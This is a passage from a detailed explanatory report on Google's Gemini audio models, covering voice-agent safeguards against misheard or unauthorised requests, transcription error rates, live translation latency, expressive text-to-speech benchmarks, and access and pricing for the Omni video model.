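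For now, these models look good enough to handle simple requests with a person ready to take over, but too unreliable to complete complicated ones alone. That applies most to banking, although Google Cloud suggests using the Live API for agents that triage "everyday banking requests", which could mean sorting them and passing the hard ones on.

### Misheard and unauthorised requests

An open microphone can pick up speech from a television, a colleague or a child that sounds like an instruction. Fortin and Schaeff wrote in March that 3.1 Flash Live had become better at telling relevant speech from traffic and television, and at completing tasks in noisy places, though they gave no figures. Google DeepMind makes similar claims for the 3.8 generation and says it reliably handles phone numbers, order IDs and email addresses. Developers can also turn on "proactive audio", which lets the model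 stay silent when it judges that the audio isn't relevant.

However, a relevant request can come from someone who has no permission to make it, such as a flatmate who says "cancel my dentist appointment" into someone else's phone, or a fraudster with a recording or imitation of the patient's voice. A function call such as the clinic's contains an appointment number and a time, neither of which proves who spoke. Google advises developers to use short-lived access tokens if an app connects directly to the Live API, but these protect the connection and don't identify the speaker.

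Identity checks are therefore safest outside the model. The clinic can send a code to the phone number on file or have the patient log in to an app. The clinic's software can then fill in the patient's identity itself and refuse any request about someone else's booking. This works even if a caller gets the model to request the wrong record, because the model doesn't have permission to open it.

Misheard details need a different remedy, because a correctly identified patient can still get the wrong appointment. If the model reads back "Tuesday the fifteenth of December, at a quarter past three", the patient has several chances to notice a mistake. If the model misheard 20 callers in a thousand and nine out of ten of them caught the error, two wrong bookings would remain. A text message with a link to undo the change could give those two patients another chance to fix the mistake.

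Confirmations take time and annoy people, so they should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. An agent for a clinic can give the clinic's opening hours without a check, but it should read back a new appointment time before changing the calendar. A bank's agent should need approval in the bank's app before it sends money. Developers can also leave a dangerous function off the list, such as one for deleting patient records, so that the agent can't use it whatever it hears.

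## How accurately does Gemini Audio transcribe and translate speech?

On English recordings, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe makes about 26 errors per 1,000 words, and its live version, Transcribe Live, makes about 40. These scores are good but not the best available, and accuracy in many other languages is much less certain. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which translates speech in one language into speech in another, is harder to judge because there is little public test data.

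According to the joint model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), Google built all three models on the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate (WER). Software compares the transcript with one that a person has checked, and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other:

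WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a patient says "please move my cleaning to Tuesday at three fifteen thanks", and the transcript reads "please move my cleaning Tuesday at three fifty many thanks". The transcript omits "to", replaces "fifteen" with "fifty" and adds "many". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%.

WER counts all three errors equally, although only "fifty" would send the patient to the dentist at the wrong time. A low WER therefore doesn't guarantee that the important words are right.

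In a ten-minute recording of 1,500 words (150 words a minute), a word error rate of 2.6% means 39 errors, and 4.0% means 60. If errors were spread at random, 77% of ten-word sentences would be error-free at the lower rate and 66% at the higher rate. Real errors cluster in difficult passages, so the share of error-free sentences should be higher, but a few sentences will have many errors.

### Why live transcription is harder

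A model transcribing a recording can use later words to identify earlier ones. In "Throw out the flour, it has weevils in it", it can tell from "weevils" that the speaker means "flour" and not "flower". A model transcribing live speech may have to choose between the two before it hears "weevils".

Transcribe Live sends two kinds of text, according to Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API*. While someone is talking, it sends interim guesses, which an app can show as captions and keep replacing. When the speaker pauses, it sends a final version. If the speaker pauses right after "flour", a later word such as "weevils" comes too late to help distinguish it from "flower".

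Waiting for the final text makes some models much more accurate. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cut the WER of Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime from 9.6% to 5.3%. But the average reduction across the models tested was only about 0.7 percentage points, and most did not improve.

Transcribe Live delivers its final text 0.40 seconds after speech ends, according to Artificial Analysis's launch-day results, which the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reproduces. In a chained voice agent, that delay adds to the caller's wait for a reply.

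### Where the 4.0% and 2.6% come from

At the launch in August, Google advertised a word error rate of 4.0% for live speech and 2.6% for recordings. Artificial Analysis measured both rates on about eight hours of English audio. Google credited the company in its launch post but didn't mention that the figures cover only English.

Half of each score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) comes from AA-AgentTalk, a private set of 469 clips that developers can't train on. Participants from 17 accent groups read scripted requests aloud on their own devices, and about 30% of the recordings have background noise. People hesitate and interrupt themselves less when reading from a script than when thinking as they talk, so these clips are probably easier to transcribe than a real phone call. English speeches from the European Parliament make up a quarter of the score, and six corporate earnings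 calls the last quarter.

The live and recorded tests use the same audio, but part of the gap between their results may come from how the testers supply it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, they normally give models for recorded speech each earnings call whole, but cut most calls into pieces of about 30 seconds for live models. When a call is cut up this way, a live model can't use a name from the start to help it recognise the same name ten minutes later.

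Google's multilingual figures come from FLEURS, a public collection of people reading single sentences in many languages. Google reports averages of 5.50% for live speech and 5.04% for recordings across "a set of top languages and locales", which its launch post doesn't list. These averages are a poor guide to accuracy in any one language and don't cover languages outside the set.

Superwhisper, which makes a dictation app, got a less favorable result in *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (2026), measuring an average word error rate (WER) of 8.2% over eight datasets. The model's WER was 4.0% on LibriSpeech Other (a set of audiobook readings), 9.1% on spontaneous English and 10.7% on recorded meetings.

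Mistakes in the reference transcripts may account for some of those errors. When Artificial Analysis corrected its earnings-call transcripts, models' WER fell by an average of 5.6 points. It had also dropped its meeting recordings, which came from the same AMI collection that Superwhisper used, because their transcripts had too many mistakes to fix. Still, people talking over one another are harder to transcribe than one person reading, so a business transcribing meetings should expect a WER above 2.6%.

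### Comparison with Chirp 3 and rivals

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe is much better than Chirp 3, the Google model it replaces. The table shows selected results from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* for recordings from late November. Speed is the number of seconds of audio that a service transcribes per second.

| Model (company) | WER | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview (Alibaba) | 1.7% | 20 |
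| Scribe v3 (ElevenLabs) | 1.9% | 56 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (Microsoft) | 2.0% | 342 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe (Google) | 2.6% | 103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high reasoning (Google) | 2.8% | 9 |
| GPT Transcribe (OpenAI) | 3.3% | 64 |
| Chirp 3 (Google) | 4.3% | 31 |

The new model makes about 40% fewer errors than Chirp 3 and is more than three times as fast. It matches Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger general-purpose model, at eleven times the speed. Google says that in live use, the final text arrives 70% sooner than with Chirp 3.

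Gemini 3.5 Transcribe ranked fifth on the leaderboard on launch day, but by late November twelve models had a lower word error rate. In a ten-minute recording, Scribe v3 would make about 29 errors and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe about 39, a difference many users wouldn't notice.

From the start, Transcribe Live was slightly less accurate than two competitors and at least 0.19 seconds slower. In the June test, Cartesia's Ink-2 had a word error rate of 3.59% with a delay of 0.21 seconds, and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime had 3.64% with 0.14 seconds. Deepgram's Flux had a delay of only 0.02 seconds but a word error rate of 7.36%, which might be acceptable for yes-or-no questions.

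### Tidied transcripts

Transcribe has two modes. Verbatim, the default, keeps every "um", repetition and false start. Smart transcription removes them, applies the speaker's corrections and adds formatting such as numbered lists.

In one of Google's examples, someone planning a meeting suggests inviting "Alice and, wait no, Bob and Carol". The smart version is "For the meeting, I think we should invite Bob and Carol." That is probably what the speaker meant, but they may have still wanted to invite Alice and only changed their mind about who else to invite. A reader can notice this ambiguity in the verbatim transcript but not in the smart one.

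For emails and notes, the tidy version saves work, and the speaker can check it before sending. It is a poor choice for a police interview because it could hide a change in a witness's story. For example, "I was at home, no, at my brother's" could become "I was at my brother's". Anyone who may need to prove what a person said should keep the audio and a verbatim transcript.

Smart transcription also raises the measured WER, even when it does what the user wants. Artificial Analysis ignores "um" and "uh" in scoring, which leaves 16 words in the Alice example. The smart version drops five of them ("so", "Alice", "and", "wait" and "no"), so its WER would be 5/16, or 31%. Artificial Analysis asks for verbatim text from models that accept instructions, so the advertised 2.6% almost certainly describes verbatim mode. That figure doesn't measure how often smart mode removes something it should have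 kept.

### Speaker labels, timestamps and custom vocabulary

Transcribe can label up to eight speakers in recordings, though Google describes labeling three or more as experimental. WER doesn't measure whether these labels are correct, so a transcript could have every word right and still attribute some of them to the wrong speaker.

The model can also give a start and end time for each word, which lets a user click on a word and hear it. Google warns that turning on these timestamps may make the transcript less accurate. Timestamps and speaker labels work only in verbatim mode. A developer who wants a tidy transcript with speaker labels therefore has to combine two results or clean up the verbatim text with another model.

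Both features reduce the maximum length of recordings that Transcribe accepts. The limit in the Gemini API drops from an hour to 30 minutes, while Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* gives a limit of 15 minutes. Transcribe Live offers neither speaker labels nor word times. Its sessions end after ten minutes, so an app that captions lectures has to keep reconnecting.

Both versions accept a custom vocabulary of up to 1,000 names and technical terms for the model to favour, though Google says up to 100 usually works best. In Superwhisper's tests on earnings calls, the WER was 8.8% without a vocabulary list and 15.8% with one. The two runs may not have used the same clips, so this doesn't prove that the list made the transcripts worse. With the list, the model found 86.7% of the special terms. Its F-score, which also penalises inserting terms where nobody said them, was 90.3%. If Superwhisper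 uses the standard formula, about 6% of the special terms in the transcripts were wrongly inserted. A long list gives the model more terms to insert wrongly, which may be why Google recommends a short one.

### Invented text

Google DeepMind warns in the model card that both transcription models may hallucinate, meaning they can write words nobody said. Such errors are harder to notice when they read fluently than when they are garbled. The risk comes with a useful ability of language models, which can guess an unclear word from context. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of earlier speech recognition systems, found that systems that use a language model to produce the text had the best average accuracy in English.

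Word error rate (WER) doesn't reveal much about invented sentences because it counts wrong words regardless of their meaning. If a model adds an invented 15-word confession to a 1,500-word transcript, the WER rises by only one percentage point.

There is little independent evidence on Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. In *Feedback on gemini-3.5-transcribe*, a post on Google's developer forum, a Slovak user reports that words in what looked like Cyrillic appeared five to eight times in the transcript of a recording of about six minutes, although the user had told the model to expect only English, Slovak and Czech. The user also reports that the model wrote some Slovak speech as Czech. The post comes from one angry customer who didn't publish the recording, so it can't establish an error rate, but it identifies a failure that an English benchmark would miss.

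### Accents and languages

The Slovak complaint fits Google Cloud's own language list, which labels Slovak "Experimental". Google advertises more than 85 languages, but Google Cloud labels only 29 of the list's 86 entries "Supported", and four of those 29 are varieties of English. The other 57 are "Experimental", including Czech, Thai, Hebrew, Latin American Spanish, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili.

Accents within English are harder to assess. Google says the model handles regional accents, and AA-AgentTalk includes many, but the average error rate can be low even if the model does badly on one accent. If 16 of 17 equally large accent groups had a WER of 2% and the other had 10%, the overall figure would be about 2.5%.

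Superwhisper measured a 4.6% error rate on Australian English, but that result is weak evidence of accuracy on accents that are rarer in training data. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) tests speech recognition on African-accented English across several countries and fields of work. It came out nine months before Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, so its original results can't include that model. Until someone runs those tests on it, a call centre in Lagos would learn more from trying the model on its own recordings than from the 2.6% figure.

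### How Live Translate works

Google announced Live Translate on 9 June, according to Codersera's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, a guide for developers. The model translates between more than 70 languages. Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API* compares it to an interpreter. An app streams speech to the model and receives translated speech while the person is still talking, whereas the live dialogue models respond only after the speaker's turn ends.

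The model has to decide how long to wait before it speaks. In German, "Ich habe den Termin am Dienstag abgesagt" means "I cancelled the appointment on Tuesday", and the main verb comes last. Until the speaker says "abgesagt", the sentence could still mean that they confirmed the appointment. English puts the main verb near the start, so the model must either wait for almost the whole sentence or guess. A caption can be corrected after a wrong guess, but a listener will already have heard the spoken translation.

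Google measures the delay in two ways, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) defines. Initial latency is the time from the start of the original speech to the start of the translation. Word-level latency is an average over matching words:

word-level latency = average of (start of translated word − end of original word)

If three words end at 1, 2 and 3 seconds and their translations start at 3, 5 and 5.5 seconds, the delays are 2, 3 and 2.5 seconds, for an average of 2.5. Only this word-level average would show whether a system starts quickly and then falls behind. Google claims that the newer Gemini 4 Live Translate starts in under two seconds, but that doesn't include the delay for later words.

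Google measures translation accuracy with AutoMQM, an automatic method that finds errors, sorts them by type and turns them into a score. Google also checks the output for choppy audio and changes in the voice. It ran all these tests itself, and the June model card gives no scores for any of them. Codersera repeats Google's claim that the translation stays a few seconds behind the speaker, but that doesn't show how many mistakes the model makes at that delay.

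### Keeping the speaker's intonation

Google also says Live Translate preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, but hasn't explained how. Like the live dialogue models, Live Translate takes in sound directly, so its translation can draw on the speaker's tone.

The model presumably carries over a general impression of the speaker's voice, such as high and hurried, and fits it to the translated sentence. It can't simply copy the original intonation, because Mandarin, for example, uses pitch to tell words apart, so an English speaker's rising tone could turn one Mandarin word into another. Emphasis also has to move when the word order changes.

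Google DeepMind warns that the voice may change after a long pause, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. A listener could then attribute one person's words to another. The June card also listed voices changing gender, but the August card omits this, perhaps because Google fixed the problem.

Language detection can be unreliable with non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switches between languages. The model filters background noise, but some can get through. Developers can have the model repeat speech already in the target language, but noise may then cause odd sounds in the output.

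Grab, a ride-hailing company, is testing the model for calls between drivers and travellers at pickups, according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. Those calls could combine traffic noise, strong accents and a mix of languages, and the driver and traveller may not know enough of each other's language to notice a mistake. The interface can return transcripts along with the audio, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. An app could therefore show the pickup point in writing and ask both people to confirm it.

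## How does Gemini Audio produce expressive speech?

Google's newest speech generators, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, read a script aloud and follow written directions for how to say each line. In blind listening tests, they are level with the best rivals in English and well ahead of the few rivals tested in Japanese and Arabic. Rechis and Cowen (2026) announced both models on 23 September in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*.

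Unlike the live conversation models, Flash TTS and Flash-Lite accept only text and are meant to recite it exactly. This suits them to audiobooks, podcasts and the final step of a chained voice agent. Flash TTS is more expressive and costs more, while Flash-Lite is built for speed and bulk work. At launch, Flash TTS covered 130 languages and Flash-Lite covered 101, according to *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* (Deutscher, 2026).

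### From script to sound

Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, describes the models' inputs and outputs but not the steps in between. Most published systems that generate speech with a language model work as follows, and Gemini's probably do too.

A second of Gemini's speech consists of 24,000 measurements of the sound wave, each stored in 16 bits. Predicting them one by one would be very slow, so developers first train an audio codec, which compresses sound as the compressor in a video model compresses pictures.

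A typical published codec cuts each second into 75 slices and describes each with eight tokens. The first token gives a rough version of the sound, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. To store the number 7.3 this way, the codec could choose 5 from a list of 0, 5 and 10, which leaves 2.3, and then choose 2 from a list of 0, 1, 2 and 3. These add up to 7, and a third choice could bring the total closer. If every list has 1,024 entries, each token takes 10 bits, so a second of speech takes 600 tokens, or 6,000 bits, compared with 384,000 bits for the original wave.

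The language model then predicts these tokens one after another, based on the script, the directions and the chosen voice. A direction such as "whispering" makes tokens for breathy, quiet sound more likely. The model picks each token partly at random, so two readings of the same line usually differ a little. The codec's decoder can start turning the first tokens into sound while the model is still producing later ones, so a system can begin playing a long reading before all of it has been generated. Google offers this kind of streaming.

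Token limits give a small clue to Gemini's own codec. The previous model, 3.1 Flash TTS, could produce at most 16,384 tokens, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview*, and Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, gives its longest recording as about 655 seconds:

16,384 / 655 = 25 tokens per second

That is far below 600. Google may have a much more compact codec, or it may count each slice as one token however many numbers describe it. As with Omni, the token count is more useful for planning than for working out the design. The 3.8 models can produce 64,000 tokens, which would be about 43 minutes of speech at the same rate. Their input limit of 8,000 tokens holds roughly 6,000 English words, or 40 minutes of reading, so a chapter of an audiobook should fit in one request but a whole book won't.

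### Directing a line

With 3.1 Flash TTS, developers put directions and script into the same block of text, and the model often read the directions aloud unless a clear label separated the two, as LiveKit's *A Practical Guide to Prompting Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* warned. The 3.8 models have a separate style field. Directions for a whole turn go there, in plain language, and the text field holds the words to be spoken, with tags only for brief events. A turn for a tired vet could look like this, leaving out the surrounding code:

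```
speaker: Maya
style: tired but friendly
text: <sigh> We saw forty patients today. <short pause>
      One of them bit me, <chuckle> and it was NOT a dog.
```

| Part of the script | What it should change |
| --- | --- |
| `tired but friendly` | The energy, pace and warmth of the whole turn |
| `<sigh>` | Maya breathes out audibly before her first word |
| `<short pause>` | A brief silence sets up the second sentence |
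| `<chuckle>` | Maya laughs quietly after "bit me" |
| `NOT` in capitals | The word gets extra stress |

The style applies to the whole turn. To make a speaker start tired and end furious, the developer has to split the speech into two turns with different styles. Google recommends using tags only for pauses and sounds people make, such as coughs, gasps and yawns, and advises against using them for applause or thuds.

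Scenario's *Gemini TTS*, a guide from a company that offers the models, reports a test of 3.8 with directions in the wrong notation. The model spoke a direction in parentheses word for word and ignored tags in square brackets, the style that 3.1 used. The second failure is harder to notice because the new model will still speak every word of an old script, but without following the acting instructions. Google Cloud had advertised more than 200 of the older tags in April, so many scripts may need rewriting.

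A developer can also write a script for two speakers, giving each a voice and a style for every turn. To make one speaker react while the other is talking, the developer puts the reaction between vertical bars. For example, adding `|oh no|` after "bit me" should make Maya's colleague say "oh no" over her line. Google says that more elaborate overlaps, such as two people counting down together, work best on Flash TTS.

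A single request can include at most two speakers, and both must use Google's ready-made voices. For a play with three characters, or a dialogue between custom voices, the developer has to generate each turn separately and join the recordings. The model then generates each turn without the audio of the previous one, so a reply may not match the energy of the line before it unless the developer uses the style field to correct for this.

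### Designing a voice

Google supplies 30 featured voices and a larger library, which Deutscher puts at more than 2,000. Developers can also create a voice by describing it, for example as "a retired ferry captain in her sixties, low and dry, never in a hurry". Google's service returns an audio sample and an ID for use in later requests. A project can store up to 200 custom voices, and Google deletes any that go unused for a year. Copying a real person's voice from a recording is a separate feature that requires that person's consent.

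Google's sources disagree about which model can create a voice from a description. Google DeepMind's product page, *Speech generation*, limits this feature to Flash TTS, while the developer guide lists "voice design" for both models. Both could be right if Flash TTS creates the voice and Flash-Lite can then read text in that voice.

According to the guide, Google trained the models to "anchor on the audio reference first". This suggests that a stored voice reaches the model as an audio sample, or as something computed from one, even though developers send only text. That would explain why Google tells developers to set age, gender and accent when they create the voice, and not in the style field. A style direction to sound like an old man conflicts with a young woman's stored voice.

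### Is 71.4 really better than 70.8?

Google DeepMind reports that Flash TTS ranked first on the Voice Design Benchmark, a test by the startup Hume AI of how well models create voices from descriptions.

| Model | Overall, English | Accents | Single voice qualities | Multilingual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 71.4 | 60.8 | 74.6 | 3.82 |
| ElevenLabs Voice Design v3 | 70.8 | 45.4 | 76.6 | 3.65 |
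| Inworld Voice Design | 69.8 | 35.8 | 76.3 | 3.57 |

The overall lead is probably meaningless. Google DeepMind gives neither the number of voices tested nor a margin of error. If the scores were simple success rates, it would take about 44,000 independent tests per model to distinguish 71.4 from 70.8 with the usual 95% confidence. The 15-point lead on accents would take only about 80, so it is likely to be real. ElevenLabs' two-point lead on single voice qualities, such as a raspy or breathy sound, would take about 3,500.

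The overall figure is also hard to reconcile with the category results. ElevenLabs trails Gemini by 15.4 points on accents and leads by only 2 points on single qualities, yet it almost ties overall. Either accents count for little in the total, or ElevenLabs gained ground on tests that the product page leaves out. A studio has good reason to try Gemini first if it needs a Scottish accent, but not if it needs a gravelly voice.

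The gaps are larger on Hume AI's Overall Quality Index for reading scripts aloud. Flash TTS scored 0.920 and Flash-Lite 0.914, compared with 0.840 for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6, 0.783 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.706 for Eleven v3. The improvement over 3.1 was much larger for dialogue between two speakers, where the score rose from 3.60 to 4.14, than for single style tags, where it rose from 4.31 to 4.34.

### Google's link to Hume AI

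Alan Cowen, who co-wrote Google's announcement, used to run the startup Hume AI. He and several of its key engineers joined Google DeepMind in January, under what eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) described as a major licensing agreement. Eight months later, he and Rechis launched models that Google promotes with Hume AI's benchmarks.

So these results are not independent. Hume AI has a commercial relationship with Google, and it also offers to evaluate other companies' voice models, as its *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* shows. But not all of its incentives favour Google, because Hume AI's *Model Architecture* advertises Octave, a speech generator that competes with Gemini and has its own voice design.

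People who spent years at Hume AI deciding what good speech sounds like now help build Google's models, and they may aim for the same qualities that Hume AI measures. The models' high scores could then be accurate by Hume AI's criteria but overstate how much the speech impresses other listeners. This subtle bias is more likely than someone adjusting the scores, for which there is no evidence.

The choice of index, labelled "Reliability x Expressiveness" in Google DeepMind's table, also favours Google. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study by Hume AI's own researchers, had already compared 31 speech systems. The researchers collected 785,679 ratings, with at least three listeners for each clip, and didn't tell listeners which model they were hearing. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS came first for acting (3.97 out of 5) and expressiveness (3.64), and the older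 Gemini 2.5 Pro came first for reliability, which means reading things like codes and drug names correctly. No Gemini model was in the top five for keeping a voice recognisable under strain or stable over a long reading.

An index of reliability and expressiveness therefore combines two areas where Google was already ahead. Ayllon and colleagues concluded that a single total hides such differences and recommended reporting each ability separately. Google DeepMind claims "major improvements in long-form stability" for 3.8 but gives no score for it.

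Google DeepMind doesn't specify whether people or AI models judged the Voice Design Benchmark. This matters because Ayllon and colleagues found that AI judges agreed only moderately with people about expression, with an average correlation of 0.47. When they removed the tests in which the text or instructions revealed the intended emotion, the correlation fell to 0.25. For that reason, they kept human ratings as their main evidence.

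### Blind votes in seven languages

Google DeepMind also published Elo ratings from Voice Arena, which collects blind votes on pairs of recordings:

| Language | 3.8 Flash TTS | 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | 3.1 Flash TTS | Eleven v3 | Cartesia Sonic 3.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1,061 | 1,087 | 1,051 | 986 | 1,068 |
| Japanese | 1,232 | 1,152 | 1,148 | 1,048 | – |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1,104 | 1,134 | 1,094 | 1,040 | 1,080 |
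| Vietnamese | 1,135 | 1,156 | 1,099 | 1,043 | – |
| Standard Arabic | 1,204 | 1,181 | 1,135 | 1,020 | – |
| Hindi | 1,106 | 1,076 | 1,086 | 1,052 | 1,104 |
| Mexican Spanish | 1,152 | 1,146 | 1,092 | 1,015 | 1,089 |

Flash TTS does best in Japanese, where it scores 184 points above Eleven v3, so listeners should prefer it in about 74% of paired comparisons. It is level with Cartesia in Hindi and third in English, behind Flash-Lite and Cartesia.

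Google's cheaper model beats the more expensive Flash TTS in three of the seven languages. In English it leads by 26 points, which equates to winning about 54% of votes, but Google DeepMind gives no vote counts or margins of error. Voice Arena's *TTS Benchmark* (2026) counted 899 decisive English votes for Gemini 3.1 in a June round. If the newer ratings are based on a similar number of votes, a 26-point lead could easily be due to chance. Even so, the results are no reason to pay for Flash TTS to read ordinary English. Google recommends it mainly for demanding acting, complex dialogue, rarer dialects and long narration, which votes on ordinary clips may not test.

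The June round had the same pattern across languages. Gemini 3.1 won 91.5% of its decisive votes in Japanese and 80.9% in English, its lowest share of the six languages, apparently because rivals have concentrated on English.

### An outside test with real speech

The best check on these claims comes from Askable Labs (2026), a research group that took 100 emotional passages from recordings of real interviews and had 17 models, not including Flash-Lite, read the transcripts. Listeners then compared pairs of clips drawn from the models' readings and the original recordings. The English study has 15,217 comparisons.

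| System | Overall rating, English |
| --- | --- |
| Eleven v4 | 1,109.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 1,107.1 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 1,105.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1,089.0 |

These four are effectively tied. Eleven v4 leads Gemini 3.8 by two points, but the uncertainty ranges from 24 points behind to 32 ahead. Gemini 3.8 is also not clearly better than 3.1 here, although it scored much higher than 3.1 on Hume AI's index. Google DeepMind's tables include Eleven v3 rather than v4, which came out after Google made its comparisons.

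Flash TTS was also second in Spanish but fourth in French, where Eleven v4 was clearly first. Those rankings are less precise because Askable Labs' *VOICE-H* leaderboard has only about 5,500 comparisons for each language.

Eight models scored higher than the human recordings, which were interviews with background noise, muffled microphones and people describing upsetting events in a flat voice. Listeners often marked the interviews down for sound quality. The result shows that people like clean, well-acted audio, and it isn't evidence that the models sound more human than real people do.

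Artificial Analysis runs a separate ranking based on listeners' votes. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS scored 1,211 there in April, ahead of Eleven v3 and just behind Inworld 1.5 Max, according to The Decoder's *Google ships its most expressive Gemini 3.1 text-to-speech model yet*. Google, ElevenLabs and Inworld have since released newer models, so that position is out of date. Google DeepMind's page for the 3.8 models doesn't give an Artificial Analysis score.

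### Drifting voices and awkward pauses

Drift is a gradual change in voice, pace or sound quality during a reading. *Google's New TTS Can Act, But Can It Handle 5 Minutes?* (Sharma, 2026) includes a Reddit user's complaint that 3.1 Flash TTS became badly distorted after a minute or two of a four- to five-minute recording and sped up towards the end. One complaint is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Hume AI's study, in which the model did not rank in the top five for long readings.

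Token-by-token generation makes drift hard to avoid. If the voice rises slightly in one sentence, the next continues from the higher pitch. These changes have far more time to build up in a 40-minute reading than in a ten-second test clip.

Google has reversed its advice on preventing voice drift since the spring. In April, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised by Google's example prompt for 3.1, which described a radio presenter's character, a studio at night and how the presenter bounced to the music, all for a few sentences of speech. In its 3.8 guide, Google says long profiles like that are the most common cause of voice drift. It also warns against telling the model to keep the voice steady, because any extra text makes drift worse. It recommends that developers try an empty style field first, add a few words only where a line needs them, and break long replies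 into shorter turns.

Keeping a voice consistent can make it less expressive. Ayllon and colleagues found that a voice's identity was hardest to maintain through whispering, shouting and sudden changes of emotion, and that some systems kept the voice steady only by weakening the laughs and gasps they were asked for. Short directions may keep Maya recognisable for a whole chapter, but they also give the author less control over how she performs it.

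Timing is the weakness listeners notice most in 3.8 Flash TTS. Askable Labs' raters criticised its hesitations 40 times in 1,631 appearances, compared with 14 in 1,630 for Eleven v4, and one French listener disliked its long stops at commas. Google's guide recommends writing "uh" and "hm" into scripts to make the speech sound natural, but these complaints are a reason to listen to the result before using many such fillers. The voice itself drew 2.9 complaints per 100 appearances, the fewest of any model in the English test.

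## Who can use the models, and what do they cost?

In November, free users could make videos with Omni 1.2 Flash in Flow and Google Vids. In the Gemini app, only subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's top plan, could use the model. Developers paid about 7 cents per second of 720p video. A ten-minute voice call would cost roughly 12 cents at the March rates for 3.1 Flash Live, an older model.

### Access by product

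This table covers November, plus the two models that Google added on 2 December.

| Model | Where | Who could use it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omni 1.2 Flash | Gemini app | AI Ultra subscribers | Oberoi |
| Omni 1.2 Flash | Flow | Free users too, perhaps without every feature | Oberoi |
| Omni 1.2 Flash | Google Vids | Free users too, for clips of up to 15 seconds | Oberoi |
| Omni 1.2 Flash | Gemini API | Paying developers | TrustList |
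| Omni 1.2 Flash | Google Cloud console | Businesses | Oberoi |
| Omni Flash | YouTube Shorts | Shorts users, since the May launch | Google |
| 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Gemini app, Gmail, Keep | Users of Google's voice features | Li |
| 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Gemini API | Developers | Fortin and Schaeff |
| 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini API, Google Cloud | Developers and businesses | Google, Google Cloud |
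| 3.5 Transcribe | Gemini API, Google Cloud | Developers and businesses | Google, Google Cloud |
| 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS | Gemini API | Developers | Google |
| Gemini 4 Live | Gemini app, Search Live, Gemini API | Rolling out from 2 December | TestingCatalog |
| Gemini 4 Live Translate | Google Translate, Meet | Rolling out from 2 December | McNeal |

The limits of free access to Omni 1.2 are unclear. Google told free users of Flow that they could "Direct scenes and multi-turn edits", but Oberoi notes that the company didn't promise them every feature. Free users of Vids get the longer clips, but might not get the other improvements.

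In August, Nangia and Fortin announced that subscribers to the cheaper paid plans, AI Plus and AI Pro, would get Omni 1.1 in Flow and scene extension in the Gemini app. In November, however, a Pro subscriber who wanted 1.2 had to use Flow or Vids instead of the Gemini app, and free users could try it there too. Oberoi considers it plausible that Google will eventually add 1.2 to the Plus and Pro plans.

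In late October, Google still barred users in most of Europe from editing uploaded videos. For example, an advertising agency in Paris could generate a new clip of a shoe, but couldn't upload its own footage of the shoe and change the background.

Businesses also have to check whether a model is generally available or still in preview. Google made Omni 1.2 generally available in the Gemini API on 5 November, according to TrustList. The status of Omni 1.1 was less clear, because Google called it "stable" in the Gemini API while Google Cloud labelled it a preview. Google Cloud also offered 1.1 only through its "global" region, which may rule it out for companies that have to process their data in one country. Google DeepMind lists the audio models 3.8 Live, 3.8 Live Extended Thinking and 3.5 Live Translate as generally available.

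### What a video costs

With version 1.2, Google cut the price of Omni's video output by 31%, from $17.50 to $12 per million tokens. The table shows what video costs at each resolution under the old and new prices, based on each resolution's token rate.

| Resolution | 1.1 Flash, per second | 1.2 Flash, per second | 15-second clip on 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 360p (draft) | $0.034 | $0.023 | $0.35 |
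| 720p | $0.101 | $0.070 | $1.04 |
| 1080p (upscaled) | $0.152 | $0.104 | $1.56 |
| 4K (upscaled) | $0.304 | $0.209 | $3.13 |

A 15-second clip at 720p costs about $1.04, or about 7 cents a second. *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) lists the June version at 10 cents a second, so the same 15 seconds would have cost $1.50.

Few people get a usable clip on the first try, so the price of one clip understates the cost. Suppose a developer makes four 15-second drafts at 360p, picks the best and generates it again at 720p:

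4 × $0.35 + $1.04 = $2.44

At the 1.1 rates, the same work would have cost about $3.55. Making four attempts at 720p without drafts would cost $4.17 on version 1.2. A draft costs a third as much as a 720p clip, so drafting saves money whenever the developer expects to need at least two attempts. If the 720p version doesn't match the chosen draft and the developer has to generate it again, the total rises to about $3.48, which is still less than four 720p attempts.

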